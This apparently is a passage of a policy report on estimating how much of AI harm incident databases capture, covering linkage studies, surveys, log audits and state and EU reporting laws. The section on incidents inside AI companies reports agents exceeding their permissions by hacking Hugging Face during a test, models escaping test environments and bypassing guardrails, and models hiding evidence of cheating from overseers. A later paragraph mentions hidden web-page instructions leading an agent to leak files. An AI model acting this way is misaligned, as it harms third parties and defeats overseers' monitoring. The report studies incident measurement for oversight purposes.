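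An independent team could also measure how much the contributors miss. It would draw 1,000 newspaper issues at random, search them for incidents that fit AIID's definition, and look up each incident in the database. If the team found 50 incidents and AIID had 5 of them, AIID would be capturing about 10% of the incidents in those newspapers. An incident that ran in many papers is more likely to turn up, so the team would have to give it a smaller weight. The work would take 500 hours at half an hour per issue, and the team would have to repeat it every year or two. It would not measure incidents that no newspaper covered.

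### A linkage study of driverless-car crashes

Driverless cars are the best place to start estimating recording probabilities, because companies already have to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal regulator. AIID's monthly totals matched California's crash reports poorly. A linkage study would go beyond totals by checking which individual crashes have an AIID record.

The researchers would first list every federally reported crash involving automated driving since 2021, merging different companies' reports of the same crash. Companies have not had to report some kinds of minor crash since June 2025, so the researchers would exclude those kinds from every year.

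Two people would then separately compare AIID's records with the list, using the date, city, company and description of each crash. A third person would settle disagreements, and the researchers would repeat the analysis without the doubtful matches. AIID crashes with no match would also be worth investigating. Some would fall outside the federal rules, but companies might have failed to report others.

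The recording probability for a group of crashes is the share of them that have an AIID record. To estimate it by severity, place and year together, the researchers could fit a logistic regression:

**log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b × severity + c × place + d × year**

The invented figures below cover three years and use severity alone.

| Crash | Federal list | Also in AIID | Recording probability | Weight |
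|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 20 | 10 | 50% | 2 |
| Minor injury | 200 | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| Damage only | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 100 |

AIID has only about ten driverless-car incidents a year, so 30 matches in three years is realistic. Dividing the data by three levels of severity, four cities and three years would make 36 groups, many with no matches. A multilevel model would help with the groups that have few or no matches, as it does for pollsters, but the researchers could probably detect only large differences.

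They would then apply the same weights to a later year. Suppose AIID gains six records of serious crashes, six of minor injuries and four of damage only. The weighted estimate is 6 × 2 + 6 × 20 + 4 × 100 = 532 crashes. If the federal list for that year also has about 530, the weights still give an accurate total. If it has 265, crashes have become about twice as likely to be recorded in AIID, and the old weights overstate the total by a factor of two.

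With so few records, chance would typically move the estimate by about 240, so even a twofold error could go unnoticed. AIM might have more crashes than AIID, and six times as many would reduce the typical chance error to about 100. The researchers should also check whether the weighted count predicts the federal figure better than the raw count does, since otherwise the weights aren't worth using.

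A federal list already exists for counting these crashes, so the study would be useful mainly for showing how quickly AIID's recording probabilities change. If they never changed by more than 30% from one year to the next, analysts would have some basis for assuming a similar limit for other accidents in public places, such as those involving delivery robots. The limit would be much harder to defend for deepfakes or unfair loan refusals. The probabilities themselves would not apply to other harms, so researchers would need a separate study for each kind of harm that leaves official records.

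Some reporting systems come close to a complete count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Each report would then need a weight of only 1.1. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

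### Surveys, audits and usage data

For harms without official records, researchers could ask a random sample of people whether AI had harmed them. This works best for common harms that victims recognise. Suppose 1 in 5,000 adults loses money to a deepfake scam each year. A survey of 20,000 adults would cost $200,000 at $10 per interview and find about four victims. If 1 in 1,000 respondents wrongly said yes, because they misremembered the date or blamed AI for an ordinary scam, the survey would also count about 20 people who were not victims, and the estimate would be six times too high.

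The results would be much better for a harm that affects 2% of adults, since the survey would find about 400 real victims and still only about 20 false ones. Interviewers could also ask whether victims had told the police, the company or a journalist, which would give a rough estimate of how often victims disclose incidents. But surveys can't reach people who have died, usually leave out children, and miss anyone who doesn't know that AI was involved.

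A random audit of company logs could find harms that victims never noticed. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month, and the company's software flags 100,000 of them as possibly harmful. Auditors choose 1,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 unflagged ones at random and read them.

| | Conversations | Read | Harmful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 30,000 |
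| Not flagged | 99.9 million | 10,000 | 2 | about 20,000 |

The estimate is about 50,000 harmful conversations, but it depends heavily on the two that the software missed. The 95% confidence interval for the second row alone runs from about 2,400 to 72,000. To narrow it, auditors would have to read many more conversations that turn out to be harmless. At two minutes each, the 11,000 in the example would take about 370 hours, so the main obstacles are probably privacy and the company's permission rather than labour.

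Company logs don't show whether anybody followed the chatbot's advice, and they leave out models that people run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers have trouble observing incidents when they release their models' weights for anyone to download. For AI agents, a transcript may not be enough. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that companies keep logs of an agent's activity and information about the tools it used, so that investigators can find out why something went wrong. The same logs would let auditors recognise more of the harm.

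Published usage figures are the cheapest of these sources, but they measure only exposure, and companies choose what to publish. If a company reports weekly users one year and messages the next, an analyst cannot calculate a consistent rate. The figures would also have to count the kind of use in which the harm can occur. The total number of ChatGPT messages is a poor denominator for medical errors if the share of messages about health is changing.

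The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), requires developers to publish a report with each new model. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include the number of users.

### What current laws supply

The existing reporting laws will provide little of the data that weighting needs.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
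|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Providers of high-risk systems and, separately, of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What they must report | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | Much the same | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights |
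| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| What the public sees | No individual reports; anonymised totals go to the legislature | No individual reports | No general duty to publish reports |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm that results from such a risk, as well as any death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or by the theft of its weights. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

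Almost none of the incidents in AIID would meet these conditions. For example, a wrongful arrest, a fake nude image or a suicide after months of chatbot conversations would normally not meet them.

California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. It will be anonymised and aggregated, so researchers won't be able to match it to individual records in AIID. A linkage study would need access to the confidential reports. Researchers could perhaps work inside the state agency and publish only the estimated probabilities.

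New York's law takes effect on the same day. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and the reports will be exempt from its public-records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). One incident could therefore produce three state reports. Without names or shared identifiers, an analyst who added the states' totals would count it three times. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for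 financial regulators, which would make duplicates easier to find.

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act has the widest scope of these duties, because it covers high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and lending. But the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. The separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models already applies.

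### Incidents inside AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents had coordinated on a message board, apparently to do better on the test. OpenAI described the break-in as its most severe incident of this kind, but California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

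GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities and that the public learned of recent incidents like this one from companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen its law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

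On 16 September, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or done something else that evaluators would consider problematic.

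| Count in September 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Episodes under review at OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers | Tens of thousands |
| All entries in AIID, for every company and year | About 1,700 |
| Incidents in OpenAI's disclosure of 16 September | 6 |

These numbers count different things, so dividing them does not show that AIID misses more than 90% of incidents. Most of the episodes under review are not known to have caused any real-world harm, and some happened when testers were trying to make a model misbehave. AIID's editors would normally reject a failure that occurred only in testing. The internal count also includes unsuccessful attempts. The units differ too, since one of OpenAI's six incidents involved 27 separate summaries in which a model had inserted instructions to itself. An analyst would have to apply AIID's definition to a random sample of the internal episodes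 to find out how many incidents AIID is missing.

Internal counts also need a denominator. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a company flags 2% of 500,000 runs, it counts 10,000 episodes. If it doubles its testing the next year and still flags 2%, it counts 20,000, although the model is no more likely to misbehave. A harder set of tests could also raise the rate without any change in the model. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but that experiment used a task that was impossible to solve without escaping.

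### Why compulsory reports are also selected

A legal duty to report doesn't make the recording probability 100%. The law's thresholds determine which incidents count, so they can affect the trend. If more companies train models with over 10²⁶ operations, more will have to report, and the total could rise even if no model becomes more dangerous. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some incidents will no longer count. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power suit agents poorly, because agents' risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them.

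The definitions could change as well. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year whether to update terms such as "frontier model". The law also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require reports to the state. California's count of reported incidents could then fall because companies had started reporting to the federal government instead.

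Compliance will probably vary too. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report, but its fines of at most $1 million per violation apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company may also fear that its report will help someone sue it. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies and people reasons to avoid reporting, and want the state to make reporting less burdensome.

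Detection may be the biggest problem, because California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. Suppose two companies each have 20 reportable incidents. One monitors its models closely and discovers 16, and the other discovers four. If both report everything they find, the more careful company will look four times as dangerous. Companies also search harder after a scandal. Matias and Zhang write that the Hugging Face break-in led developers to find similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. A rise in reports after July 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that models had started misbehaving more often.

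OpenAI has since introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case. It plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. This should make its disclosures more complete, so their number will probably rise even if incidents don't become more common. The number could also fall if models get better at hiding what they do. In one of OpenAI's six incidents, models left instructions for their future selves to hide evidence of cheating.

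Better rules would reduce some of these problems. GovAI recommends that compulsory reports include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in. It also recommends that regulators specify what data developers must preserve. Measuring trends would also require companies to report how much they used or tested the model and how they found each incident. Regulators could then compare rates measured the same way, such as the number of incidents a fixed monitoring system finds per million conversations.

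### Learning from incidents or counting them

Many people who work on incident reporting think databases should help engineers and regulators learn from individual failures. Sean McGregor started AIID because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes, and he modeled it on aviation's accident records. If an agent sends private files to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions, the developer needs to know how the instructions got through. It can fix the fault without knowing whether this happened 40 times or 4,000.

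Measuring trends can also interfere with learning from incidents. To measure a trend, editors would have to search the same way every year and record the fiftieth nearly identical deepfake scam as carefully as the first. They would learn more by looking for unfamiliar failures and changing their searches when they discover a neglected region or technology. AIID has few editors, so recording routine cases leaves them less time for new ones.

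Companies may also share less if others use the number of reports to judge them. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely serve both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals often require opposite designs. A count of incidents per company could discourage reporting much as the threat of a fine does, even if nobody intended it as a penalty.

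The public databases are not especially good for learning either. Ezell and colleagues point out that the databases rely mostly on public information and usually lack the records that would reveal an incident's cause, such as an agent's written reasoning. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by AIID's founder, explains that companies don't supply more because a victim's lawyers could obtain a detailed written account of a harm and use it in court. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. That might make products safer, but it would not give outsiders any data.

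The same post calls AIID the world's "standard measure of AI harms", so even its founder does not treat it purely as a tool for learning. A regulator with a limited budget needs such a measure to know which harms are common, and a developer that has fixed a fault needs one to know whether the harm became rarer.

But AIID doesn't have to count everything to meet these needs. The developer could audit a random sample of its logs before and after the fix, and the regulator could commission a survey or require regular audits. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare left gaps and produced data that analysts couldn't compare, which suggests that collecting more voluntary reports would be a poor substitute for these audits and surveys. AIID's editors could then keep looking for unfamiliar failures and record how long they spent searching, so that analysts don't mistake the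 results of a longer search for an increase in harm.
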